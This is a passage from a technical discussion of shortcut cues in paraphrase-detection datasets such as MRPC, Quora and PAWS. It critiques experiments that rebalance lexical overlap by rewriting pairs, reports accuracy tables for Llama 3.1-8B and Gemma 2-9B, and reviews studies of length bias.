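| Medium | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| High | 250 | 100 | 175 | 175 |

On the original pairs, a rule that accepts high-overlap pairs, rejects low-overlap pairs and guesses on the rest is right 65% of the time. Rewriting 75 high-overlap paraphrases to share fewer words and 75 low-overlap non-paraphrases to share more removes this advantage, lowering the rule's accuracy to 50%.

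Llama 3.1-8B did the rewriting, with up to three attempts to reach the required overlap, which a program measured. Measuring overlap does not show whether the label is still correct, and rewriting two different statements to look more alike could make it wrong.

Sun and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B on the original and the rewritten data. They compared the results with those from Razor, an earlier rewriting method that assumes the bias comes from particular words. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

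| | Quora | MRPC | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1-8B** | | | |
| Original data | 86.3 | 75.3 | 62.2 |
| Razor | 85.5 | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Overlap rebalanced | 85.7 | 77.4 | 65.3 |
| **Gemma 2-9B** | | | |
| Original data | 87.0 | 73.4 | 57.1 |
| Razor | 86.5 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| Overlap rebalanced | 86.5 | 75.4 | 60.5 |

The experiment uses MRPC only to test how well training on other data transfers. It therefore cannot show that training on MRPC makes models rely on overlap, or that rebalancing MRPC would stop them from doing so.

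The gains on MRPC are also small. Sun and colleagues tested on the 408 validation pairs, so a gain of two points is eight or nine pairs. Scores varied by half a point or less between runs, but that reflects only the randomness of training, and a different set of pairs could give a different result. For example, if the new training changed 40 of a model's answers, a net gain of nine would be less than one and a half standard errors. Gemma's similar gain is only partly independent evidence, because both models were trained on the same rewritten data and tested on the same pairs.

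The gains on both datasets are more persuasive than the MRPC gain alone. A model that simply accepted more pairs would tend to improve on MRPC, where most pairs are paraphrases, but do worse on PAWS, where most are not. We would expect gains on both if the model had become less likely to accept pairs because of high overlap and to reject them because of low overlap. Recall by class would test this explanation, but Sun and colleagues report only accuracy.

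Even if the gains are real, removing the correlation may not have caused them. Rewriting also gives a model more varied sentences to learn from, and the researchers did not try rewriting the same number of pairs without changing the balance. They rebalanced overlap in the natural language inference data too, which could have helped with paraphrases.

Sun and colleagues rebalanced only lexical overlap, the most prominent of the three features, so their experiment provides little evidence about syntactic similarity. Rewriting a sentence to change its overlap usually changes its structure and keywords too, so the other two correlations may have weakened, but nobody measured them.

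### What rebalancing MRPC itself would take

MRPC has twice as many paraphrases as non-paraphrases, so the rule of equal counts would not work without discarding pairs or changing labels. The weaker condition, P(Y|B) = P(Y), is achievable and requires about 67% of the pairs to be paraphrases at every level of overlap.

In Peinelt and colleagues' split of the corpus, 83% of the pairs with more similar wording are paraphrases, compared with 52% of the rest. Rewriting about 670 of the less similar non-paraphrases (11% of the corpus) to share more words would bring both groups to 67%. It would also add the hard non-paraphrases a model needs to learn that shared words alone don't make two sentences paraphrases.

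Such an experiment would be a much more direct test than training on Quora. It would keep the news sentences and the class balance the same, unlike Liu and Soh's MRPC-R1, which changed the balance. If a model trained on the rewritten pairs did better on both swapped and heavily reworded sentences, the correlation in the original corpus would be the likely cause of the earlier failures. A fair comparison would also need a version of the corpus with the same amount of rewriting but the original correlation.

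A model trained on Quora can fail on MRPC for reasons other than overlap. In *R-DEIM Net*, Pushp, Prajapati and Sarma (2026) trained a 76-million-parameter model on Quora that classified only 50.9% of MRPC pairs correctly. They attribute this partly to MRPC being "specifically designed with high lexical overlap but distinct semantics". That description fits many PAWS pairs but not most MRPC pairs.

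Pushp and colleagues' model scored 50.9% on the standard MRPC test set, lower than a model that accepted every high-overlap pair would score. It must therefore have rejected at least 23% of the paraphrases. They had trained it with an extra penalty for wrongly accepting a pair, which probably made it too strict for MRPC. Further training on MRPC raised its accuracy to 69.5%, only three points above the constant baseline.

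### Length as another surface cue

Rebalancing overlap can leave other shortcuts in place. One candidate is the difference in length between the two sentences. In *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured this as the difference in word count divided by the length of the shorter text. They sorted Quora's test pairs into four groups, from smallest to largest difference. Paraphrases made up 41%, 45% and 38% of the first three groups but 24% of the last.

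They then removed pairs until each group had the same share of paraphrases. BERT's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.6%, and the other three models lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The models probably use length to some extent, but it accounts for little of their accuracy. Part of the drop could have come from removing pairs that were easy for other reasons.

Jiang and colleagues did not test MRPC, where this cue should be weaker. MRPC's filters required the shorter sentence to be at least two-thirds as long as the longer one, which limits the relative difference to 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly rejected a paraphrase pair of tweets about Microsoft buying a startup. The tweets have 10 and 22 words, a relative difference of 1.2, so MRPC's filters would have excluded them.

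Sentence length still carries some information within that limit, but word overlap captures part of it. A 20-word sentence, for example, can share at most 67% of the words in a 30-word sentence. Length seems to add little beyond word overlap, since Das and Smith's classifier with length features did hardly any better than their n-gram model.

The total length of a pair is a separate cue that MRPC's ratio filter does not control, since two 10-word sentences and two 35-word sentences both pass. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested whether language models learn this cue from examples in a prompt. They took the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other, then checked whether accuracy on new pairs depended on length. For MRPC, one of their seven datasets, the paraphrases in the 16-example setting averaged 35 words and the non-paraphrases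 86, including the words of the prompt. When they made the paraphrases the longer class, the averages were 80 and 34.

Across the datasets, models generally began to learn the bias with about eight examples, and the effect usually grew with more examples. Larger models were not consistently less affected in the range from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Schoch and Ji present the MRPC results only as charts, and their detailed discussion covers other datasets, including PAWS.

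The examples were deliberately chosen as a worst case. In MRPC's validation set, non-paraphrases are on average only 3.4 words longer than paraphrases (61.2 against 57.7, again including the prompt), so randomly chosen examples would rarely show such a strong pattern. Random examples counteracted a length bias that Llama 3 had learned during earlier fine-tuning, while examples with the opposite bias led it to learn the opposite shortcut.
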